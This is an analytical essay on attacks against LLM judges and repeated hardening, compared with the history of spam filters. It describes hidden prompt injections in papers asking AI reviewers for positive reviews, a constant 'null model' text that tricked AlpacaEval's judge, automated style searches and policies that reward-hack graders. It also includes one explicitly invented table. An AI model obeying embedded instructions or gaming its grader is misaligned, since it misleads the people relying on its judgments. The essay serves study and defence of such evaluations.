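# The arms race between LLM judges and the attacks optimized against them

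## What LLM judges are, who attacks them, and what convergence would mean

An LLM judge is a language model that scores, ranks or accepts the outputs of people or other models. Its operator gives it a prompt containing a question, one or more answers and grading instructions. The practice spread mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave it its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and reported that GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

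That figure describes answers that nobody had written with the judge in mind. Once a grade matters, the people being graded benefit from finding outputs that score well without being good, and the judge's operator benefits from blocking those outputs. Spam filtering is an older example, in which senders reword their mail until it passes. It is still unclear what happens when this contest repeats. Judges might become hard to fool, settle at a tolerable error rate, keep returning to earlier weaknesses, or replace old weaknesses with new ones.

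### How a judge grades

Zheng and colleagues describe three forms of judging. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to a question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. In reference-guided grading, it also gets a correct solution to check against. The number of possible comparisons grows quickly, since *n* models make *n*(*n*−1)/2 pairs, or 45 for ten models and 4,950 for a hundred. Single scores avoid this growth, but they can miss small differences and may shift when the operator changes the judge model. The choice usually depends on the task. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes comparison as central to preference collection, and places single scores in rubric-based grading, educational feedback and reward modelling.

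A reference answer helps an LLM judge when the question has a right answer. In a test on ten maths questions, with the answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 when given a reference solution. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found a smaller gain on open-ended tasks, where a reference raised agreement with human labels from 67.8% to 73.6% across 11 open models.

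High accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't make a judge safe. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a small judge that compares maths answers with a reference. It was about 98% accurate on ordinary answers, but it accepted a lone opening brace as a correct solution on 63% of problems. A judge's false-positive rate, the share of bad answers it accepts as good, can therefore be low on the bad answers people normally write and very high on a particular string.

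A reward model is closely related to a prompted judge. *JudgeStealer* (2026) defines it as a function, learned from human preference data, that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. It usually gives no explanation, and it gets its criteria from training data, whereas a prompted judge gets them from written instructions. The difference matters little to an attacker, because both turn an answer into a score and both can make systematic errors.

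LLM judges are now used in several places where their scores have consequences. On chatbot leaderboards such as AlpacaEval, a judge compares each model's answers with those of a reference model, and the share of wins sets the ranking. In safety tests, researchers send harmful requests to a model and a judge decides whether the reply was harmful. In peer review, some venues have openly added AI assessments, and others receive them unofficially. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed reviewers at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference with over 24,000 papers. Of the respondents whom the organisers had barred from using language models, 22.5% reported using one, so authors had reason to write for an LLM judge even where the rules prohibited it.

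The remaining major use is training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, tries many answers, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When no simple rule can check the answers, developers often use an LLM judge to score them.

### Three kinds of attacker

*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack in a way that also applies to the other uses of LLM judges. Let *V*(*x*) be the merit that responsible human experts would assign to a submission *x*, and *f*(*x*) the judge's score. An attack is a changed version *x*′ for which *f*(*x*′) is much higher than *f*(*x*) while *V*(*x*′) stays about the same as *V*(*x*). Such versions exist whenever some feature of the text affects the judge's score but not the experts' assessment. Attackers differ mainly in how they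 look for those features.

The simplest attacker is a person who thinks of a way to get a better score. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a hidden instruction to AI reviewers in a now-retracted article in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University, found one such instruction in a preprint by searching the file for the word "Ignore". This attack is static, meaning the attacker wrote it in advance and did not change it in response to any defence, so an operator who knows the trick can look for it.

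A search program can make more attempts. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, built one that starts from a decent answer, applies one of eight style changes, submits the result and reads the score. It keeps estimating how much each change raises the score on similar answers, and divides its attempts between changes that have worked and changes it has barely tried. With 25 queries per answer, it raised the score in more than 65% of cases, by one to two points on a nine-point scale, while preserving the meaning. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar search on scientific papers, changing only the abstracts, and report a success rate of about 38%.

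Those two percentages are not comparable because the studies define success differently. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that get the attacker what it wanted. Yang and colleagues count any strictly higher score as a success, while the 38% for the paper-review attack counts only statistically significant rises between eight reviews before the rewording and eight after. If any increase in the average counts, the paper-review attack succeeds more than 60% of the time, but a rewording with no effect would also succeed by luck in just under half of cases. A reworded answer may also really be better. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, account for this by subtracting the change in a separate quality measure from the change in the judge's score.

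Some safety tests sample a very large number of replies from a model, looking for a harmful one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that this may unintentionally exploit the judge's weaknesses. With enough samples, the judge will mislabel a harmless reply as harmful, and the tester will record a successful attack on the model.

The third attacker is the policy itself, which can exploit the judge without any theory of how it works and without anyone intending to deceive it. In the training method that Lyu and colleagues used, the policy writes eight answers to a problem, the judge grades them, and the algorithm shifts the policy toward answers that scored above the group's average. If one of the eight is an empty phrase that the judge happens to accept, that phrase becomes more likely next time. Raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Unlike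 a human attacker, the policy is limited because training can only reinforce outputs it already produces now and then, so even a severe flaw goes unexploited if the policy never triggers it.

### What an attacker may know

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) sorts attacks on image classifiers by what the attacker can see, and the same categories fit LLM judges well.

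- An attacker with the judge's weights can calculate how each small change to the text would move the verdict. Anyone can do this against a judge whose weights are public.
- An attacker who sees scores can submit variants and follow the numbers upward.
- An attacker who sees only the verdict, accepted or rejected, has to feel for the boundary between the two.
- An attacker who sees nothing can practise on a stand-in model and hope that the result transfers.

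*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses the same four levels. It adds that an attacker with full access also knows the defence and can design an adaptive attack, which is one made or searched for against the particular defence under test.

Keeping a judge secret gives its operator less protection if attacks optimised against other judges also work on it, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Yang and colleagues found that each judge has its own stylistic weaknesses, so an attack that works on one doesn't readily work on another. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that abstracts optimised against one reviewing model and prompt could still raise scores when either was changed, so an author can sometimes gain an advantage without access to the reviewing model. These results may be compatible, because rewriting a whole abstract probably changes features that many models reward,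 whereas a learned sequence of small edits fits one judge closely.

An attacker's level of access is also a poor guide to how much it learns in total. The policy in Lyu and colleagues' experiments receives only the reward, but it collects 256 graded answers per training step for 300 steps, or 76,800 in all, compared with 25 for the style-editing program.

In most of this work, the attacker controls only its own submission. Li, Xu and colleagues state the usual assumptions that the attacker cannot alter the judge's instructions or weights and, in a comparison, cannot see the rival answer. Some attackers have more access. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks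 on a judge's training from attacks on the finished judge, and reviews an experiment in which poisoning 1% of the training data tripled the attacker's score. Training attacks matter for repeated hardening because an operator who retrains the judge on submissions gives the submitters some influence over the next judge.

### Where repeated hardening could lead

Hardening is any change meant to make a judge resist attack, such as retraining on known attacks, a new prompt, an added detector or a panel of judges. Suppose that in each round *j*, attackers search for weaknesses in the current judge, and the operator then hardens it for round *j*+1. Let *S*(*i*, *j*) be the success rate of attacks found in round *i* against the judge of round *j*. Then *S*(*j*, *j*) is the success rate of fresh adaptive attacks, and *S*(*i*, *j*) for *i* < *j* is the success rate of old attacks on a newer judge.

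If the judge becomes robust, *S*(*j*, *j*) falls toward zero. Held-out attacks, which the operator uses only for testing and not for hardening, should fail too, since otherwise the judge may only have memorised the attacks it was hardened against. In a tolerable stalemate, *S*(*j*, *j*) falls and then levels off above zero, with further rounds changing it less and less. Both outcomes count as convergence. How high a level is tolerable depends on the use. A leaderboard can still be useful with a few wrong verdicts, but a training reward may not be, because the policy can learn to use one wrongly accepted pattern in most of its output.

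In a cycle, the operator's fix for the newest weakness reopens an older one, so *S*(*i*, *j*) drops for some early *i* and later climbs again. Nobody will notice unless they have kept the old attacks and go on running them.

In displacement, the old attacks still fail, but new ones work just as well elsewhere, so total harm does not fall. Lyu and colleagues saw this on a small scale. In two training runs, they used a rule to block the pattern that the policy had exploited first in an earlier, otherwise identical run. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, starting 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. However, they had planted all the patterns in the policy beforehand, so a substitute was always available, and they tested only one repair per run rather than a series of rounds.

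To interpret these success rates, readers also need to know how many queries, how much money or how many hours it takes to find each new attack, and how accurately the judge scores honest answers. Accuracy matters because a judge could block every attack by rejecting every answer. Li, Xu and colleagues tested a defence that breaks the text into different units before the judge reads it. It cut attack success by about 43 percentage points but preserved only about 30% of the judge's normal scoring on clean answers.

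The figures below are invented. They illustrate a case where, after each round, the operator adds every attack found so far to the judge's training data, and attackers get the same search budget every round.

| Round (invented data) | Success of previously known attacks | Success of fresh adaptive attacks | Queries per fresh success | Accuracy on honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 60% | 40 | 91% |
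| 2 | 21% | 58% | 42 | 90% |
| 3 | 4% | 61% | 39 | 91% |
| 4 | 0% | 59% | 41 | 90% |

The change in round 4 is displacement, because the third column hasn't moved and a new attack still takes as many queries as before. An operator who tracked only the second column would wrongly conclude that the defense had won. If the queries per success had instead risen from 40 to 4,000 with the success rates unchanged, the hardening would have helped in a way that success rates don't measure, because many attackers would no longer find an attack worth the effort.

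The third column is also the hardest to fill in accurately, since a low success rate can mean a strong judge or a weak attacker. Brendel and colleagues made this point about image classifiers in 2017: many defences merely obstructed the attacks then in use, which led researchers to claim robustness prematurely. If attackers have better models in round 4 than in round 1, the success rate may also stay level even though the judge has improved considerably. Comparing rounds therefore requires either an attacker of constant strength or some record of how much stronger it became.

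No one kind of evidence supplies all of these measurements. The history of spam filters and of judges in use shows what real attackers do over years, but it lacks a controlled comparison. Game theory shows which outcomes follow from stated assumptions about payoffs and information. Experiments and training runs can directly measure attack success, cost and accuracy on honest inputs, but usually for few rounds and against attackers the experimenters chose.

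## What happened to spam filters and LLM judges in use

Since the late 1990s, email providers have been hardening spam filters against people who profit from fooling them, so spam filtering has a much longer record in use than LLM judging. A false positive in spam filtering, unlike in LLM judging, is a legitimate message that the filter blocks.

### Hand-written rules and word counts

In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) describes spending about six months writing rules to recognize spam. A single rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam he had collected, with 1.2% false positives. But the last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more good mail.

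He then switched to a statistical filter, in which a program works out from examples which words matter. Graham gave it about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones. If a word occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* good ones, its spam probability is

*p* = (*b*/*B*) / (*b*/*B* + 2*g*/*G*)

with a floor of 0.01 and a ceiling of 0.99. The 2 makes occurrences in good mail count double, because losing a real message is worse than receiving spam. For each new message, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

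*P* = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ / (*p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ + (1−*p*₁)(1−*p*₂)…(1−*p*₁₅))

Graham's filter treats a message as spam if *P*, the message's combined spam probability, is above 0.9. In his mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99, and combining just those two words gives a *P* of 0.9997. The filter missed fewer than 5 of every 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail.

Graham thought that most earlier anti-spam techniques had worked like pesticides that breed resistant insects. He was more hopeful about this one because the filter keeps learning from new mail, so a new disguise soon becomes evidence of spam. Each filter would also learn from its own user's mail, so a spammer who tuned a message to get past one couldn't count on getting past the others. He also asked how well spammers could do if they knew exactly how the filter worked, which is what an adaptive attack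 tests. He answered that they would have to make spam indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail, which he thought was difficult for someone trying to sell something.

A year later, Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that filters were winning. His own still caught over 99.7% of spam, although for a couple of months he had been seeing messages apparently designed to beat statistical filters. Misspelling suspicious words had backfired. His filter gave "Viagra" a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998, because hardly anyone writes the second form in legitimate mail. Some spammers padded their messages with random words or passages from books, an early form of the good-word attack. This did little, since most of the added words were no more typical of Graham's mail than of spam.

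Graham expected only one evasion to work, which was rewriting the sales pitch in neutral language. He wrote that spammers' software couldn't do that and "it would take AI". His filter let through 0.3% of spam, most of it a line of plain text and a link. Graham found this encouraging, because a pitch one click away reaches fewer people. But his figures come from a single mailbox, which was unusually full of programming terms that no spammer would think to include. Spammers also had no way to test messages against his filter.

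Jeremy Bowers, a blogger, had predicted the opposite in 2002. In *Arms Race*, he described a cycle in which a new technique works very well for early adopters and then becomes popular. When a major internet provider adopts it, spammers can no longer reach the few people who would have responded, so they find and share a way around it. He predicted that statistical filters would be largely useless three months after a major provider began running them on its servers.

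About four years later, Bowers admitted in *The War On Spam* that he had been wrong. He had never seen an attack as good as the one he would have written, and he suspected that anyone able to write it could earn more in a legitimate job. He still doubted that filters could survive a well-chosen attempt to poison their training data. If Bowers is right, the filters succeeded partly because the spammers were unskilled, and that success wouldn't carry over to attackers with better tools.

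### Hotmail's experience

Spammers can practise against a large provider's filter. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) describes how this happened at Hotmail, Microsoft's email service. Heckerman and colleagues at Microsoft began work on statistical filters in 1997. The first filter the team shipped was trained on the mail of 20 users, who labelled it by hand, and Microsoft then left the filter unchanged for many months. This was good enough while spam was fairly static, but as more people used filters, spammers learned which words to avoid and which harmless ones to add.

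By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to say whether a message they had received was spam or good. Its engineers could train a new filter from scratch on over a million messages in about an hour. Spammers could easily open Hotmail accounts and send themselves test messages until one got through. Some kept watching those accounts during a mailing and changed the message when it stopped arriving.

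Goodman and colleagues report how common two tricks were in spam sent to Hotmail in 2003 and 2004. Both were meant to hide a word like "free" from the filter while the reader still saw it. The first replaced letters with their HTML character codes. Legitimate mail hardly ever encodes ordinary letters this way, so the trick was easy to detect, and its share of spam fell from 5% to 0%. The second broke words up with invisible comments or tags. Spammers could do this in many ways, some of them hard to detect, and this trick's share rose from 7% to 15%.

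This looks like displacement, since spammers dropped the method that had stopped working and did more of the one that still worked. But the percentages cover only what spammers sent. Without knowing how much of it reached inboxes, we can't tell whether total harm stayed the same.

Cormack's tests bear more directly on that question. He coordinated the spam track of the Text REtrieval Conference, a US-government-supported programme in which research groups evaluate their methods on the same data. In his tests, old and new machine-learning filters performed about equally well on old and new mail, but filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. At Hotmail, some techniques worked well on a broad range of historical mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of deployment.

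These findings are compatible if spam keeps changing without becoming harder to recognise. A filter then needs recent examples, but with them it does as well as filters ever did. Goodman and colleagues left open whether spam was getting harder to recognise or whether spammers were "simply rotating from one technique to another, without making absolute progress". One way to find out would be to run old filters on current spam. If spammers were only rotating, a filter from several years earlier should sometimes start working again when an old trick came back.

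Either way, users were fairly well protected. Spam grew from about 10% of all mail in 1998 to as much as 80% by 2007, but only a small fraction of it reached them, and the three authors describe spam as an annoyance that had stabilised at a tolerable level. This matches the tolerable stalemate defined earlier, although the filters would soon have deteriorated if Hotmail had stopped retraining them.

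### From the message to its sender

Goodman and colleagues note that there may be too many ways to disguise a message's content. Many researchers therefore turned to features that a spammer can't easily hide. The most important was the IP address of the machine that sends the mail. Providers shared blacklists of addresses known to send spam. Most lists were updated hourly, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address within the hour, then moved to another. Others rented home computers that specialists had infected with viruses. Blacklists also blocked some innocent people, such as a sender who had inherited a spammer's old address.

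Defenders next began checking senders' identities, because a spammer could get past a filter by forging a name on a user's or administrator's safe list. SenderID, released in 2004, let a mail server check whether a message came from the domain it named. By 2007, almost 40% of good mail complied with it. At first, more spammers than legitimate senders used it, registering new domains and proving that their mail came from those domains. This did not defeat SenderID, because its purpose was to make reputations reliable. A filter could now learn that a shop's mail was good without a spammer being able to forge the shop's name, and a newly registered domain had no good reputation.

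Providers also compared new messages with known spam, which they got from user complaints and from trap accounts that should receive no legitimate mail. This works because spammers send the same message to huge numbers of people. It complements a statistical filter, since a spammer who finds one wording that passes the filter can't send it to everybody and has to vary each copy so that it still gets past the filter.

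Image spam met both conditions. Spammers put the sales pitch in a picture and surrounded it with random, harmless text. At first they mostly stored the pictures on the web, and many providers responded by blocking web images. Spammers then embedded the pictures in the messages, which used more of their own bandwidth. Providers began matching identical pictures, so spammers varied them slightly, and some cut them into pieces that fitted together only when the message was displayed. Software that reads text in images was too slow to run on mail servers and probably not accurate enough.

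Image spam is evidence that spammers did more than rotate between tricks, because they kept one that had failed and improved it. Graham reported in 2003 that sending spam as an image made it easier to catch, because the HTML needed to display the image was suspicious. By 2007, randomised images with innocent-looking text were among the hardest spam to identify automatically.

### Spam filters in 2025 and 2026

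Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, or about 14 billion a day, and more than 99.9% of all spam, phishing (mail that impersonates a trusted organisation to steal passwords or money) and malware, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. Microsoft (2025) reports screening an average of 5 billion emails a day. It detected about 8.3 billion email phishing threats in the first quarter of 2026, according to its review of that quarter, and 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second, according to KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026*.

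Counts of blocked mail are weak evidence of who is winning, since they rise both when attackers send more and when filters catch more. The 99.9% figure is more informative, but it depends on an estimate of the spam that Gmail missed. Complaints measure what reached users. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (December 2024) reports that users complained of 35% fewer scams in their inboxes in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier. But users can't report scams they don't recognise, and better scams are probably harder to recognise.

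The obstacle to rewriting spam that Graham described no longer exists. Research by Columbia, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks found in 2025 that AI wrote more than half of spam emails, according to Columbia Engineering. The lead author, Hao, said that attackers mostly used AI to remove typos and grammatical errors and had not changed their strategies. Removing those errors still makes the emails harder to detect.

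Language models seem to help attackers more when they write a different message for each person. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* tested this on 7,700 people, using personal information from web searches. Personalised messages got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones, and the generic ones did equally well whether a human or a model wrote them. The study measured how people responded, so it doesn't show that personalised mail passes filters more often. It might do so, because the provider has fewer near-identical copies to match.

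Defenders use language models too. Google trained one on phishing, malware and spam, and reports that it lets the company block 20% more spam and check about a thousand times as many user complaints each day. So far, cheap machine-written text doesn't appear to have caused the collapse that Bowers once expected, although most of the evidence comes from companies that sell or run the filters.

Attackers still switch methods quickly. In early 2026, Microsoft tracked phishing attacks that put a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs, in front of the fake sign-in page so that security scanners were less likely to reach it. The most common way to deliver these attacks was an HTML attachment in January, an SVG image file in February and a PDF in March. By March, the number of these PDFs had more than quadrupled in a month, and SVG files had fallen to 7% of the total. Microsoft's analysts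 think the attackers were testing which formats got past email defences.

Phishing by QR code rose from 7.6 million attacks in January to 18.7 million in March. A QR code hides a web address inside a picture, where a text scanner may not find it. This is a kind of return to image spam, but the QR code has the added advantage of moving the victim from a work computer to a phone that the employer may not protect.

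Microsoft has also acted against the businesses that supply attackers. Its report *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) describes Tycoon2FA, a subscription service that generated tens of millions of phishing emails a month. In early March 2026, Microsoft, Europol and others disrupted the service's servers. Phishing linked to the service fell by 15% that month, and victims became much less likely to reach a working phishing page. The operators then moved most of their sites to other hosting companies, in what Microsoft calls a partial recovery.

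### Answer length and the null model

Records of LLM judges in use go back only a few years. One of the best-documented episodes concerns the AlpacaEval leaderboard, which uses 805 instructions. At the time, both the judge and the reference model that entrants had to beat were versions of GPT-4.

AlpacaEval's designers knew that its judge preferred longer answers, but they left this alone because the data they had analysed showed a similar preference in people. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the preference much further than human readers would have allowed. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by changing only one line of the reference model's prompt. The model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

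Their repair left the judge unchanged and corrected its verdicts afterwards. They fitted a regression to predict the judge's preference on each instruction *x*:

P(win) = logistic(*θ* + *φ* tanh(*Δ*/*σ*) + *ψγₓ*)

Here *θ* is the model's overall quality relative to the reference model, *Δ* is the difference in length between the two answers, *σ* is the standard deviation of that difference, and *γₓ* is the difficulty of the instruction. The fitted numbers *φ* and *ψ* determine how much length and difficulty matter for that model. The tanh function flattens out, so each additional paragraph counts for less. The corrected win rate is the average prediction over all instructions with the length term removed. It estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the reference answers.

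After the correction, the reference model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same prompt changes. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Many proprietary models moved up, and the largest falls were among open models trained on human preferences. This fits the suspicion that those models had exploited the length bias, whether or not anyone intended it.

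Dubois and colleagues also considered how a developer might attack the correction by cutting short the answers on which a model did badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length and compensate for them. They added a small penalty on the length coefficient to prevent this. Some manipulation was still possible. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions (2024)* moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% by changing the requested length.

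LLM judges also had a much larger weakness, unrelated to verbosity. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question. They first tried texts that contained self-praise or told the judge how to vote, but these won less than 1% of comparisons. They then wrote a text that made the judge misread the structure of its prompt, and improved it with an automated search. They assumed that the benchmark's questions were secret, so they ran the search on other, public questions.

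| Entry on AlpacaEval 2.0, October 2024 | Win rate before length correction | Win rate after length correction |
|---|---|---|
| Best verified model | 51.3% | 57.5% |
| Constant text written by hand | 59.5% | 76.8% |
| Constant text improved by search | 76.9% | 86.5% |

Although the correction reduced one kind of gaming, it rewarded another by adding almost ten points to the null model's best score. The model's constant text was short, and the regression treated that as a disadvantage to correct for.

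Two simple defences failed. In the first, the benchmark's operator would publish only paraphrases of the judge's prompt and keep the real wording secret. Zheng, Pang and colleagues optimised a text against paraphrases, using a smaller open judge, and it still won 92.1% of comparisons under the original prompt. The second defence rejected text that was too improbable according to a language model. The team set the limit loose enough to let all the reference model's normal answers through, and the hand-written constant text also passed.

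The smaller judges were harder to fool by hand. The hand-written text won 2.9% of the comparisons judged by one model and 0.4% of those judged by another, possibly because these models were worse at following instructions and so less easily misled by it. An automated search then raised both figures to about 95%. Testing with only the hand-written text would have made these judges look nearly immune.

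The researchers demonstrated all of this against models from 2023 and 2024, and published their method so that benchmark operators could respond. The demonstration doesn't show how many real leaderboard entries cheated. Anyone who reads a few answers can easily spot an entry that gives one answer to every question. But the same text also raised an ordinary model's score when the researchers attached it to that model's real answers, and other developers could look for something subtler.

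### Instructions hidden in papers

On 1 July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had tried to influence AI reviewers by hiding instructions in papers on the preprint site arXiv, in white text or tiny type. It had found 17 such papers, from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to TechRepublic's *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments*. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for similar phrases and found 18 papers. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance and two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

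It is unclear how well these instructions worked. Lin cites an experiment in which inserted text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in his own test the hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. Some authors defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin replied that a genuine trap would expose the reviewer without benefiting the author, whereas the instructions he found all benefited the author.

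Conferences responded mostly with rules and penalties. In July 2025, ICML's *Publication Ethics* page declared hidden prompts scientific misconduct, even though the conference had forbidden reviewers to use language models. Its organisers had found hidden prompts in a handful of accepted papers but didn't reject them, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. ICLR's 2026 policy on language models treated a hidden prompt as attempted collusion, and also held the reviewer responsible if the prompt produced a positive review. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warned that one offending paper could lead to the rejection of every paper by any of its authors, including senior researchers who knew nothing about the prompt.

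ICML then used hidden instructions itself to find reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but did so anyway (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). For each paper, the organisers chose two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file telling any language model to include both in its review. The chance of choosing a given pair was less than one in ten billion, so a review that contained both had almost certainly come from a model. The organisers checked every flagged review by hand. They found that 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, broke the rule. These were submitted by 506 people, and the organisers rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among those 506.

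The trap and the attack both depend on the tendency of language models to obey instructions inside a document they have been asked to assess. Shortly before the submission deadline, Agarwal and colleagues found that most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. This was after the *Nikkei Asia* report, so the publicity hadn't led developers to fix the weakness. If they do fix it, neither the organisers' trap nor dishonest authors' attack will work. A model may be more likely to follow an instruction to include a harmless phrase than one to praise a bad paper, because including the phrase doesn't conflict with what the reviewer asked for.

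Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trap is easy to get round and may catch only careless people who paste a model's output straight into the form. The trap was public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, adopted a similar trap later in 2026. The Transmitter reported in *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) that several reviewers soon noticed it. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, saw the hidden text after converting a paper to a Word document. He assumed that the authors had put it there and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden prompts in a second paper and reading about them online.

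Authors haven't stopped hiding prompts either. Lin's search in July 2025 found none in published papers or on the preprint site SSRN. By November 2026, Retraction Watch had reported one in a journal article and one in an SSRN preprint. The prompt in the preprint was in a figure, in the same colour as the graph, which made it hard to see. The journal article's publisher, Taylor & Francis, investigated it and retracted it for breaching editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). The method has also spread beyond science. In August 2026, Techdirt reported on a litigant who had hidden prompts in court filings and hid more after being caught.

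Screening software can look for invisible text, but it can't find the reworded abstracts that Li, Zhang and colleagues tested, which contain nothing hidden and look like ordinary editing. If journals start to screen every file, ambitious authors will probably switch to rewording, though there is no field evidence yet on how many have.

### Where the comparison with spam breaks down

Spam has to sell something, so however a spammer disguises a message, a human must still read it, understand the offer and follow a link. Graham was optimistic in 2002 largely for this reason. Any disguise that makes the pitch vaguer also makes it less profitable. Many attackers of LLM judges have no such constraint. The null model's answer was worthless to any reader and still ranked first. An author gaming peer review is partly constrained, because the paper must still look respectable to human editors and readers.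 A policy in training is the least constrained, because its outputs may go only to the judge.

Mail providers also get a constant supply of correct labels, because recipients know whether they wanted a message and tell the provider at almost no cost. Hotmail's filters could recover from an attack within days because thousands of people had already marked the new spam. Operators often use an LLM judge because they can't afford human labels, so there may be nobody to correct the judge when it is fooled. AlpacaEval's rankings could at least be compared with Chatbot Arena's, but a new model needs weeks or months to collect enough votes there, and comparing overall rankings wouldn't identify the individual answers that had fooled the judge.

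The third advantage of mail providers is that they see who is sending and how much. A spammer makes money by mailing millions of people, and that volume helps providers blacklist the address and match the text. A single gamed paper or leaderboard entry can make an attack on an LLM judge worthwhile. Identity is still useful in some kinds of judging. The ICML penalties depend on it, since researchers who lose all their papers for a year can't easily return under another name. During training, though, every answer comes from the same policy, so the operator has no trusted senders to favour and no bad ones to block.

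These differences mostly favour the spam filter, so it would be optimistic to assume that LLM judges will settle at a tolerable error rate just because spam filters did. The spam record is better evidence that a defender with fresh labels and several independent signals can keep up for decades with attackers who adapt within days.

Field records also leave out the attacks that nobody noticed. Lin could find only papers whose public version still contained the instruction, worded in one of the phrases he searched for. He would have missed anyone who sent a conference one version and posted a clean one. At ICML, hidden phrases caught about 1% of all reviews, while 22.5% of the reviewers who were barred from using a language model and answered Dudík's survey reported using one. The first figure is a share of all reviews, including those by people who were allowed to use a model, and the hidden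 phrases could not catch a reviewer who reworded the output. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that most violations went undetected. A survey of authors who tried to influence an AI reviewer would probably miss a larger share, because they would have more to lose by admitting it.

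## What game theory says about repeated hardening

Hotmail's records did not show whether spammers were getting better or only rotating through old tricks. Three years earlier, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) had modelled spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter's owner, each with their own costs and payoffs. In a simulation of repeated play, the two cycled endlessly through the same strategies. Later theorists identified some conditions under which such a contest settles instead.

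### A spammer who counts the cost

In the simulation, the spammer earns 20 for every spam message that gets through and nothing for one that doesn't. The filter's owner earns 1 for each correct decision, loses 1 for each spam message the filter misses, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the run, for each good message it blocks. Changing a message also lowers the spammer's payoff. In the simplest version, the spammer can only add words, and loses 1 for each word added.

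The filter is a naive Bayes classifier, a relative of Graham's. It adds up a score for each word and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. The spammer knows the scores. For a message *x* that the filter would block, let *x*′ be the version that gets under the threshold most cheaply, *W*(*x*, *x*′) the cost of the changes, and Δ*U* the gain from getting a message through. The spammer's best strategy *A* is then

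*A*(*x*) = *x*′ if the filter would block *x* and *W*(*x*, *x*′) < Δ*U*

*A*(*x*) = *x* otherwise.

Here Δ*U* is 20, so the spammer disguises a message that needs 15 extra words, but doesn't bother with one that needs 25.

An owner who knows this rule can work backwards from it. For each incoming message *x*′, the attack-aware filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into *x*′:

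*P*(*x*′ | spam) = Σ *P*(*x* | spam), over every *x* for which *A*(*x*) = *x*′

A message that lands just under the threshold, with several unusually innocent words, now becomes suspicious because disguised spam tends to end up there.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 good ones from a linguistics mailing list. These are the results with a penalty of 10 for blocking good mail:

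| Spammer's method | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the attack-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not tested |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
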